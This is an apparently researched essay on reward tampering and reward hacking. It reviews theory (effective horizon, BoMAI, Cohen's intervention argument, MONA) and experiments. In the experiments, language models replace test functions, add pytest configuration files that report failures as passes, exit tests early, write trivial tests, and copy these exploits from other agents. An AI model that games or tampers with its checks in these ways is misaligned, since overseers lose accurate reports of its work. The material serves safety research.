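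In the chain example, the plan at the far end could be either tampering or the task. Suppose a robot that plans with UCT earns a good reward by mopping nearby, and it would have to neglect the floor for 30 steps to take lasting control of its camera. The robot would probably keep mopping. Now suppose it could earn nearly the full reward by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. To do the job properly, it would have to move the furniture, which would expose more dirt and lower its reward until it had finished. The robot would probably keep holding up the photograph, even if finishing the job would earn more reward.

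### The effective horizon

Worst cases like the chain are a poor guide to how hard most problems are. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure of difficulty that accounts for what a planner can learn from random rollouts. It defines the measure using a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions *m* times, completing each trial with random actions, and averages the total reward for each sequence. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

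With *A* actions per step and *T* steps in all, GORP simulates *T*²*A*^*k* *m* individual steps. The number of rollouts can be moved into the exponent, because *A*^*k* *m* is the same as *A*^(*k* + log_*A* *m*). The *effective horizon* is the smallest exponent that works:

$$H=\min_k\,\bigl(k+\log_A m_k\bigr),$$

where *m*ₖ is the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best behaviour when it looks *k* steps ahead. An agent can make up for a short lookahead with more rollouts, and the effective horizon counts both.

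If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the sequence. The six-step tape plan is an example if any wrong step ruins it. After the correct first step, a random completion succeeds on average once in 4^5, or 1,024, tries. The robot needs about 1,024 rollouts per action to detect that the first step can lead to reward, so the effective horizon *H* is about 1 + log₄ 1,024 = 6.

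The twelve-step cleaning plan can have a much shorter effective horizon. Suppose the robot gets a single reward at the end, with one point for every correct step before its first mistake. A rollout after the correct next action always scores at least one point more than a rollout after a wrong one. One rollout per action is therefore enough, so *H* is 1, and the robot can find the whole plan with 12 × 4 = 48 rollouts. Partial credit helps the robot even when it arrives at the end, because the rollouts run that far.

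Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments, made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the generated games in Procgen, and 33 grid worlds. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing whichever action had the best average result when followed by random actions. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved 95 of the environments within five million steps. This strategy was optimal in 80 of those 95, and in 24 of the 60 that PPO failed to solve.

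A bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, and 0.74 for DQN, another standard algorithm. The worst-case bound had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved this 50-step version in under 1.5 million steps, although the worst-case bound is about 10^25 steps.

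These experiments trained agents by trial and error in ordinary games and mazes, so they don't test planners that could tamper. They do support the idea that feedback from partly correct behaviour matters more than plan length. The effective horizon also changes if the rollouts follow a trained policy instead of random actions. If that policy chose each correct tampering step with probability 0.64, about one completion in nine would succeed, and the tape plan's effective horizon would fall from 6 to about 2.6.

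### Simple plans and sharp plans

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post on an AI safety forum, started a less formal discussion of much the same question. It proposes that agents which exploit a faulty reward have often found a "sharp" policy, one that earns much more than similar policies do. The post describes an experiment that trained small language models to write text with positive sentiment, but a flaw in the reward gave them a bonus for the word "Nietzsche". The word appeared in 85% of outputs after ordinary training, and in 26% after training that penalised words earning disproportionately high reward. The models gamed the reward rather than tampering with it, and a single word was enough to collect the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that long tampering plans are sharp.

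In the comments, one participant objected that real problems sometimes need complicated, unreliable plans, while there are sometimes "simple reliable plans to seize control of the reward button". Another replied that seizing the button might be simple in the abstract but still extremely sharp, meaning that a small deviation from the plan loses most of the reward. If it takes five particular actions, WWWWW, an agent that completes them all gets as much reward as it likes, but one that does WWWWX gets very little, because a plan that is 80% tampering probably doesn't accomplish much of the task either.

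Both participants could be right, because a plan can be short to describe and still give a planner no sign that it is getting closer. With four actions per step, a random completion after the first W has only a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. The lack of feedback affects a planner that relies on rollouts or improves its plans by small changes, but not a blind search, which examines all 1,024 five-step sequences anyway, or an agent that already knows the five actions.

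Tampering plans are not always sharp. If a wrong action left the robot where it was, random actions would complete the six-step tape plan after an average of 24 attempts, and ordinary rollouts would often find it. Gaming can be even easier to find. Osei's covering policy gained a little reward for each patch of dirt it covered, so a planner would get feedback after the first patch.

Honest plans can also be sharp. A commenter on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gave the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier, where a mistake in the last few seconds is disastrous for a slow pilot, but one who reacted a hundred times faster could correct it and still land. The commenter added that even if 99% of exploits are sharp, an agent that searches more policies is more likely to find one that isn't. Greater capability can therefore make tampering easier, because the agent examines more plans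 and can recover from more of its own errors.

### A planner that finds a tampering tile

Aslanides used one of the small planners in the AIXIjs software to demonstrate reward tampering. The agent moves around a grid with walls, looking for a dispenser that gives a large reward. Aslanides added a tile that let the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent stepped on it, every observation would carry a reward of about 10^16, the largest whole number that the programming language JavaScript can safely represent. The dispenser gave a reward of 100 in a related grid world in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017).

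The agent planned with a version of UCT and looked six steps ahead. The thesis's default budget is 600 simulations, though Aslanides doesn't give a separate figure for this demonstration. At first, the agent searched for the dispenser as normal. Once the self-modification tile came within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After that, every action earned the maximum reward and the agent did nothing useful.

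With five actions, counting standing still, there are 5^6, or 15,625, six-step sequences, so 600 simulations would cover less than 4% of them. The agent only needed to find one of the sequences that reach the tile. If the tile is three rows and three columns away across open floor, 20 sequences reach it, so about one random simulation in 780 will follow one. Many more will if the agent starts closer. A single simulation that reaches the tile is enough to make that route look best, because 10^16 is so much larger than any other reward. With a cap on the reward like Holtman's, one lucky simulation would count for much less.

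A planner's limits can keep it from finding the intended task as well as the tampering. In a separate planning experiment in an ordinary grid, Aslanides found that an agent with very few simulations could not find the dispenser, even when it knew the dispenser's location. About 400 simulations seemed to be a realistic minimum. Looking further ahead made little difference by itself, because the number of possible futures grows too quickly. Aslanides and colleagues also tested an agent that guesses where the dispenser is and plans as if the guess were true. When the guessed location was more than six steps away, beyond the agent's planning horizon, it couldn't plan a route there and did nothing useful.

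The agent's model also gave tampering an advantage. In the standard model for these grid worlds, the agent knows the layout and how everything in it works, and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is. The agent headed for the self-modification tile without ever having stepped on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. It therefore knew how to tamper from the start, but still had to find the dispenser to do its intended task.

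## What the planner must know before it can tamper

Aslanides's agent knew from the start what the self-modification tile did, and Ring and Orseau assume that their agents have already learned about the delusion box. Without such knowledge, a planner would reject a tampering plan even if its search reached one. This need for knowledge is the main reason to expect a limited planner to find the intended task first.

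### Four facts about the channel

Before the cleaning robot's world-model can predict a gain from taping over the lens, it has to contain four facts:

- some physical process produces the reward;
- the camera is part of that process;
- certain actions, such as pressing tape onto the lens, change what the camera sends;
- the reward goes up when they do.

The robot has to get any missing effects from experience, from its designers or from something it reads, because planning only combines effects that its model already contains.

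Partial knowledge may not be enough either. If the robot thinks each fact has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, it gives the tape plan about a 6% chance of working. It would try the plan only if it expected very little reward from the intended task or could try the tape without losing anything.

The robot learns about its task by working, since it can observe how each stroke of the mop affects the reward. It doesn't learn from ordinary work what happens when something covers the camera lens. It might find out by accident, if a cloth fell over the camera and the count of messes dropped to zero, or by running an experiment. Until then, more work improves its model of cleaning without improving its model of tampering.

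### Boxed Myopic AI

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to make this kind of ignorance permanent. They designed Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), a theoretical agent that plans perfectly but favours world-models that use little memory. Like AIXI, it needs far too much computation to be built.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode, so it gains nothing by persuading the operator to go out and seize power on its behalf. By then, the episode's rewards are already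 fixed.

BoMAI still has to learn this, and it might learn something else. Cohen and colleagues consider a model in which the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit BoMAI's past observations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior weight BoMAI gave each. Under the stored-number model, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory.

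BoMAI's prior penalises memory. Each world-model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes, for example to update its account of the outside world. During an episode, it has only ℓ cells of working memory for predicting observations and rewards. Its prior weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

multiplied by a factor that depends on the program. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024. If β is 1/10, they divide it by ten billion. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode needs only enough cells for the room. A model in which the reward depends on outside events has to work out those events before it can predict the reward, so it should need more.

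Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its predicted rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The number the operator types is such a feature, but a number that somebody alters after the door opens is not.

The safety result relies on the *Space Requirements Assumption*. It states that any non-benign model needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment, provided the non-benign model predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour closely enough. The *Eventual Benignity theorem* then states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

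1. With enough experience, BoMAI's most probable model becomes as accurate as required about its own behaviour.
2. If β is small enough, that model will probably use no more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, every model that is this accurate and this small is benign.

The theorem covers only the long run. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, acknowledge that they can make only informal claims about what happens earlier. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is a guess, but it seems plausible, particularly if a human mentor demonstrates the effect of opening the door in early episodes.

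The theorem also does not rule out all tampering. The operator is inside the room and is part of the reward channel, so BoMAI could earn reward by giving a convincing wrong answer, or could try to blackmail the operator. Cohen and colleagues regard deception as a fault that people could correct by trial and error. They think a threat would not be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

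### Evidence that larger environments need more memory

To test the Space Requirements Assumption, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they selected the agent with the least memory among those that used neural networks and scored above the median. They measured an agent's memory by the width of its network's widest hidden layer, and an environment's size by the number of variables describing its state.

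Agents for larger tasks generally had more memory. The agent for the two-variable task had a width of 20. The widths were 64 and 128 for the two tasks with eight variables, and 400 and 1,600 for the two with 24. Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between task size and width is about 0.9.

This is weak support for the assumption. Several of the agents use algorithms such as DQN, which learn how good each action is without learning to predict the environment, so the width of their networks doesn't measure the memory a world-model needs. Both 24-variable tasks involve a walking robot, but the agent for the one with obstacles had a network four times as wide, so memory evidently depends on a task's difficulty as well as its size.

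A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues propose this test but found no existing data for it. They present their figures mainly to show that the assumption is testable. Even a good result would show only a tendency, whereas the proof requires every accurate non-benign model to be larger than the true one. The 2021 version of the paper notes that a non-benign model may not represent anything recognisable. The intuition that representing outside events takes extra memory doesn't obviously apply to such a model.

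### The signal and what it stands for

Cohen and Hutter also made the best-known argument on the other side, in their 2022 paper with Osborne, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that no observation can refute an agent's conclusion that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an example similar to The Conversation's, in which a camera points at a display. In his version, the number on the display correctly measures how good the world is. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, because nobody can give it a program that simulates the real world.

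The agent's reward could depend on the number on the display or on the number that reaches the camera. The designers want the agent to believe the first explanation, but the agent's data support both equally as long as nothing comes between the display and the camera. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal".

Holding a different number in front of the camera could separate the two explanations by refuting the idea that the reward depends on the display. No result could refute the idea that the reward depends on the signal, because the agent's reward is the signal.

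The paper's full argument makes six assumptions, the first four of which concern what the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues assume that an advanced agent will:

- come up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person could;
- understand what it can gain by learning more, and act accordingly;
- have no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended;
- be able to test the two explanations cheaply.

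The other two concern whether tampering would succeed. One is that an agent with enough available actions can probably intervene, unless some theoretical argument rules it out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it.

A limited planner may not meet the first two assumptions. Suppose the cleaning robot gives the signal explanation a 10% probability. It averages 0.6 per step from honest work and could test the explanation by holding a card in front of its lens for five steps, losing about 3 in reward. If the explanation is right, the robot can gain an extra 0.4 at every later step. The expected gain takes 75 steps to make up for the loss (0.1 × 0.4 × 75 = 3), so the test is worthwhile only if the robot has more than about 80 steps left, including the five for the test. A robot that looked ten steps ahead wouldn't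 run it. A robot that, like BoMAI, planned as if its most probable model were certain wouldn't run it either, unless the signal explanation were the most probable.

The hosts of Hear This Idea mention the objection that reward may not be the main target of advanced agents in practice. Training might leave an agent caring about clean floors rather than reward, just as a person can know that a drug would be pleasant and still not want it. Cohen replies that the argument for tampering applies to any agent that deliberately pursues reward, whatever its deeper reason. The objection has some force against agents that learn habits by trial and error, but little against a planner that chooses actions by their predicted reward, because its designers built it to pursue reward.

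The third assumption is also open to dispute, since designers can try to build in the bias they want. BoMAI's memory penalty is one attempt. The 2022 paper discusses others, including planning only for near-term reward, imitating people and avoiding risk, and raises concerns about each.

### When including the channel makes the model smaller

In both the BoMAI papers and the 2022 paper, the data fit the intended explanation and one that encourages tampering equally well, so the outcome depends on which explanation the agent favours to begin with. If it favours small models, the outcome depends on whether including the reward channel makes a model larger or smaller.

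BoMAI's model already has to predict what the operator types in the room, so modeling events outside the room as well probably makes it larger. The same would be true of a cleaning robot whose reward came from a distant server connected to ceiling cameras the robot had never seen. A model that included the server and cameras would be larger than one that included only floors and mops, and at first it would predict the reward no better.

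Suppose a robot receives pictures from its own camera, and its reward depends on the number of messes in them. It already has to predict the pictures, so it needs only one more rule, that fewer messes in the picture mean more reward. If its model also predicts that tape makes the picture black, the robot will predict a high reward from taping the lens. The intended explanation, that reward depends on messes on the floor, needs an exception for every time a shadow in the picture counted as a spill. If those exceptions take 20 bits to describe, AIXI's prior makes the intended explanation about a million times less probable than the one based on pictures.

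The answer also depends on how the agent measures the size of a model. AIXI's prior favours short programs. Cohen and colleagues point out that in one of AIXI's possible models, reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Because this is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. But a short program may need a lot of memory to run, as a simulation of a large world from a few simple laws would. BoMAI's prior could reject such a model because of the memory it needs, even if AIXI's prior favoured it. A planner short of memory may therefore overlook a tampering channel that a learner looking for short explanations would find.

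The robot can infer from the signal explanation that the reward would rise if the picture changed, but to tamper it must also know how to change the picture. If the camera is within reach, this takes little more knowledge, because any robot that understands objects knows that opaque things block the view. To change a score on a protected server, the robot would also need to know about the network, the file and the password.

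### Teaching models about exploits before training

Language models can learn from text how their testing environment works. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can bring out reward hacking in a model that already has this knowledge. They supplied it by describing exploits in the prompt and by training the model on documents about the environment.

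*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) repeated both methods with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models practised on 1,461 hard programming problems for 500 training steps. They earned reward when their code passed a test program called pytest, which ran in the same directory as the files they submitted. Three exploits could fool pytest: ending it early with a signal of success, returning an object that counted as equal to any answer, or adding a configuration file that made it report failures as passes. The configuration file is clearly tampering, because it changes how the reward channel reports results, while the always-equal object is closer to gaming.

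Hu and colleagues also ran each solution through a stricter checker that blocked all three exploits. They counted an exploit only if the solution contained one of the three, passed pytest and failed the stricter checker.

When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them. Their pass rates rose under pytest but stayed near zero under the strict checker. Prompts that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced their use but didn't prevent it. All four models also learned to use exploits when the training prompt didn't mention reward hacking and they had only read documents about the testing environment. The smallest model started later and used them less often than the others.

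The experiment gave exploits a large advantage. The models could only occasionally solve the problems honestly, and the documents gave them knowledge of the test program that they would otherwise have had to find. The experiment shows that models can turn such knowledge into working exploits when rewarded for it, but not how long they would have taken to discover the exploits unaided.

### Exploits that pass between agents

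Hu and colleagues then used two of the trained models as "source" agents. They gave another model 3, 5 or 10 of a source's passing solutions and a different problem to solve. One source mostly used the configuration file and the other mostly ended the test program early. In a separate experiment, the sources wrote plans in ordinary language for other models to carry out. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the receiving model used an exploit.

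| Receiving model | 3 examples, configuration file | 10 examples, configuration file | 10 examples, early exit | One written plan, configuration-file source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
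| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | not tested |

A few examples were enough for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that models copied the configuration file more often because it looks like a reusable part of the test setup, while an exit command looks unrelated to the problem.

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost never copied an exploit from examples, but they did carry out plans that contained one. So they could write the exploit, but probably failed to infer what the examples did. But a plan is also an instruction, so the models may have carried it out only for that reason. The percentages for plans and examples aren't directly comparable, because not every plan proposed an exploit.

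Other models copied almost nothing from sources that were given the documents but no reinforcement learning. The same was true of sources given reinforcement learning but not the documents, which suggests that 500 steps of training were not enough for a small model to discover these exploits and use them regularly. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns what other models copied from the sources and not how often the sources used exploits.

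GPT-5.5's low rates probably don't reflect a lack of ability. When its first attempt failed and it could retry with the error report, it used an exploit in 14.5% of those cases after seeing three configuration-file examples, and in 24.9% after seeing ten. It had the same examples on the first attempt, so the extra exploits came from learning that its honest solution had failed, or from having more tries.

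Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit will spread through a chain of agents that learn from each other's passing solutions. Suppose a small fraction *x* of those solutions contain exploits and each agent sees *k* of them. It has about a *kx* chance of seeing an exploit. Let θ be the probability that it then uses one, and let *u* be its chance of passing when it sees none. The fraction in the next round is approximately

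$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

If each agent sees five solutions and θ is 5%, the exploit's share halves each round when agents pass half of their problems without it, so it dies out. If they pass only a tenth, its share multiplies by 2.5 each round. In the experiments, exploits persisted in several chains on hard problems after the original source left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with the early-exit exploit, exploits became more common, and the code acquired more persuasive comments justifying them.

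Vaid (2026) separated knowing how to cheat from knowing that cheating would be accepted in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test, but they could report the fault. Writing such code would be gaming rather than tampering, since the test runs unaltered.

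Vaid showed agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In another experiment, Vaid showed no cheat but told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had neither this information nor any earlier work to look at. Many agents could therefore devise the cheat themselves, and learning what the checker accepted made more difference than learning the method. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

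Of the four facts, agents learned from the sentence that the reward would follow. Vaid interprets the sentence mainly as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning as a reason to copy. Both interpretations could be true, because agents can infer from a checker's acceptance both what will be rewarded and what the group tolerates. But neither fully explains the results when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

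Knowledge did not have this effect on every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks lack of ability is unlikely to explain this, since the model had identified the fault. He suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason.

The effect also depended on agents still being able to see the earlier work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with no earlier work. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated.

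## Exploits found by trial and error during training

A planner won't choose to tamper unless its world-model predicts a gain, but an agent that learns by trial and error can learn to tamper without predicting one. If it covers its camera by accident and its reward rises, training makes it more likely to cover the camera again, even if it has no model of how its reward is produced.

### Strengthening whatever earned reward

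Many language models and game-playing programs learn by *policy-gradient* methods. The agent draws its actions at random from a neural network, called the policy, much as the cleaning robot drew its plans from a network. The agent receives a reward at the end of each attempt, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions from better-than-average attempts more likely and those from worse-than-average attempts less likely. PPO, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested on games and mazes, is one such method.

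The robot needed about a million draws to find the tape plan, and it would need about a million more to find it again. A policy-gradient learner keeps part of what it finds, because each success makes the next one more likely. Its search therefore extends over the whole of training, so no single decision needs foresight.

In a simplified case, the network chooses among a few kinds of behaviour and gives each one a score, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities. Let behaviour *i* have probability *p*ᵢ and average reward *r*ᵢ, and let *r̄* be the average reward over all attempts. The basic method changes the behaviour's score, on average, in proportion to

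$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

A behaviour gains quickly if the agent already tries it often and it pays better than average.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at programming problems, earning 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. In one attempt, it uses an exploit that always works. If 20% of its honest attempts succeed, about 200 rewarded attempts are honest and one is an exploit. The average reward is about 0.2, so each rewarded attempt earns about 0.8 more than average. The push is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 towards correct solutions and 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 towards the exploit, so training strengthens correct solutions 200 times as much as the exploit.

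Now suppose the problems are so hard that only 0.05% of honest attempts succeed. In every 2,000 attempts, the agent solves about one problem honestly and uses the exploit twice. Training therefore reinforces the exploit about twice as much as honest solving. The agent then uses the exploit more often, which leads to more reinforcement, so a small early difference can grow into a large one.

An agent that first learns to solve problems honestly may later switch to an exploit, because each problem needs its own solution, while the same exploit may work on all of them. If the success rate of honest attempts levels off at 40%, an exploit that always works earns 2.5 times as much reward per attempt, and longer training may make it dominant. If that rate reaches 95% and the agent still tries the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, the push towards the exploit falls to about 0.00005, a sixteenth of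 what it was when the rate was 20%.

Training can't strengthen an exploit that the agent never tries. A run of 200 training steps with 256 attempts each gives the agent 51,200 attempts. An exploit with a one in 1,000 chance of turning up on each attempt would appear about 51 times, but one with a one in a million chance would have only a 5% chance of appearing during the whole run. A short training run can therefore miss a tampering plan for much the same reason that a small search can. Training the agent on documents about exploits makes it more likely to try one in the first place.

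### Whether the learner aims at reward

An agent can learn to tamper without wanting reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward is better understood as something that changes the agent than as something the agent pursues. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led to that, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Later, the agent learns that the button causes these changes. Pressing it would make the agent more likely to press it again, but training has strengthened tidying rather than choosing actions for the sake of reward. If the agent cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could make the agent tidy less.

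Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient learners such as PPO. Some other methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the highest-reward behaviour, however far away the reward is. Turner replies that these guarantees hold only if the agent explores far more than any real agent could, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner also considers an agent that hits the button while exploring early in training, and accepts that training would then make it more likely to hit the button again. So even on Turner's account, an agent can learn to tamper by accident. To prevent this, Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

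Learning to tamper can also keep an agent from doing the task. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which an agent is supposed to collect apples. The agent receives its reward as a number set by the distance between two blocks in the same world. An agent trained on this number learned to ignore the apples, go straight to the blocks and carry them away, because moving a block changed the number far more than collecting an apple did. An agent trained to copy demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone, even though it also received the demonstrations through blocks.

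In the comments on Turner's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that training could produce an agent that does aim at reward. An agent that understands the world well can get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and training favours what gets more reward. Christiano thinks that incomplete exploration would leave an agent aiming at the task only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that the match need only be good in the first examples. The agent might learn from those to aim at the task, and then avoid exploring situations that would change that aim.

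The disagreement matters most for kinds of tampering that training has never rewarded. An agent with a habit of replacing one test function might leave a different scoring system alone, while an agent that aimed at reward would look for a way to alter it. Language models are a difficult case for Turner's argument because they have usually been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, and can already reason about it. Turner acknowledged in 2022 not having analysed the effect of this earlier training.

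### From easier exploits to reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether one kind of exploit leads to another. They trained language models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave the models a task that let them edit the code that calculated their own reward. The models edited that code fewer than 50 times in about 33,000 trials.

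The low rate suggests that practice with easier exploits had given the models little general tendency to raise their reward. But a behaviour this rare can still matter if training later rewards it. With 256 attempts per training step, a one in 1,000 chance would produce an example about every four steps.

Tampering was far more common in later experiments that rewarded it directly. These experiments show how common tampering can become when training rewards it, but they used different models and tasks, so they don't show that it grew more common between 2024 and 2026.

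### Models that start to tamper, stop and resume

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also replace the function that ran the tests, although their instructions never suggested it. Training lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step.

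Both models tampered, stopped and then resumed:

- **Steps 0 to 10:** Many answers replaced the test function, but most of these attempts failed. The new functions still contained real checks, and the models' own programs didn't pass them.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **From about step 25:** The models went back to replacing the test function, now with lines that printed a message and checked nothing. These attempts succeeded and soon dominated.

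The pattern appeared across five runs of each model. After training, Phi-4-mini tampered in 99.9% of its answers to a separate set of problems, and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When Wu and Tang took away access to the test function, the two models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. Models trained without that access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

The models came up with tampering almost at once, but took longer to find a version that worked. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like from their honest attempts in between. A simpler explanation is that a few answers happened to contain empty tests and training reinforced those answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

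Wu and Tang suspected that the models resumed tampering because solving problems honestly earned them so little reward. They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never resumed tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still resumed it.

They then limited how many correct answers could influence training at each step, with caps from 50 down to 10. Lower caps shortened the honest period and led to successful tampering sooner in both models. This is stronger evidence than the change of problems, because the cap changed only how much honest success influenced training, while easier problems might differ in other ways.

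In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a similar experiment comparing easier and harder training problems. Their model, Qwen3-4B, could also earn reward by replacing the test function. They used three equal-sized sets of problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. They ran each experiment ten times and generally counted a run as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct answers.

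When nothing detected or punished tampering, every run on the hardest problem set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later, on average, on the easiest set. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on that set from 400 steps to 800 to see whether easier problems had only postponed the hacking, and found only minor differences. The delay was statistically significant, although there were only ten runs per condition.

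The model learned the exploit even though it was already succeeding honestly on 20% of attempts when training began. If it had tried the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, honest successes would have outnumbered exploits 200 to 1, but it may have tried it more often. The exploit also worked on problems the model couldn't solve, so it could keep yielding more reward per attempt than honest work, even as honest work improved. Easier problems reduced this difference in reward but did not eliminate it.

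### Withholding credit for later reward

Some tampering requires a preparatory step that earns nothing by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still strengthen that step, because later rewards count towards the actions that came before them. *MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to withhold this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training judges each action only by its immediate reward and by the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. For an action at step *i* of *T*, the two methods maximise

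$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+r_{i+1}+\cdots+r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i+a_i,$$

where *r* is reward and *a* is approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

In *Camera Dropbox*, one of the paper's three test environments, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole, and is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, twice the maximum episode length.

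Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports exact rates from training data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Both agents learned with PPO.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Pushing a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward. Ordinary training reinforces the push because of the two rewards that follow, but MONA excludes those later rewards. In this experiment, the overseer's approval was calculated from how well an agent doing the task properly would perform from each position.

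MONA might have prevented tampering simply by keeping the agent from discovering it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. During MONA training, the agent stopped doing this and learned the intended task in about as many steps as a new agent.

The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The model therefore produced part of its own reward channel and could weaken it by writing tests that covered little of the problem.

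After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward that ordinary training maximised, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models had tried weak tests followed by matching programs during training, but MONA did not credit the tests with the reward that the programs later earned.

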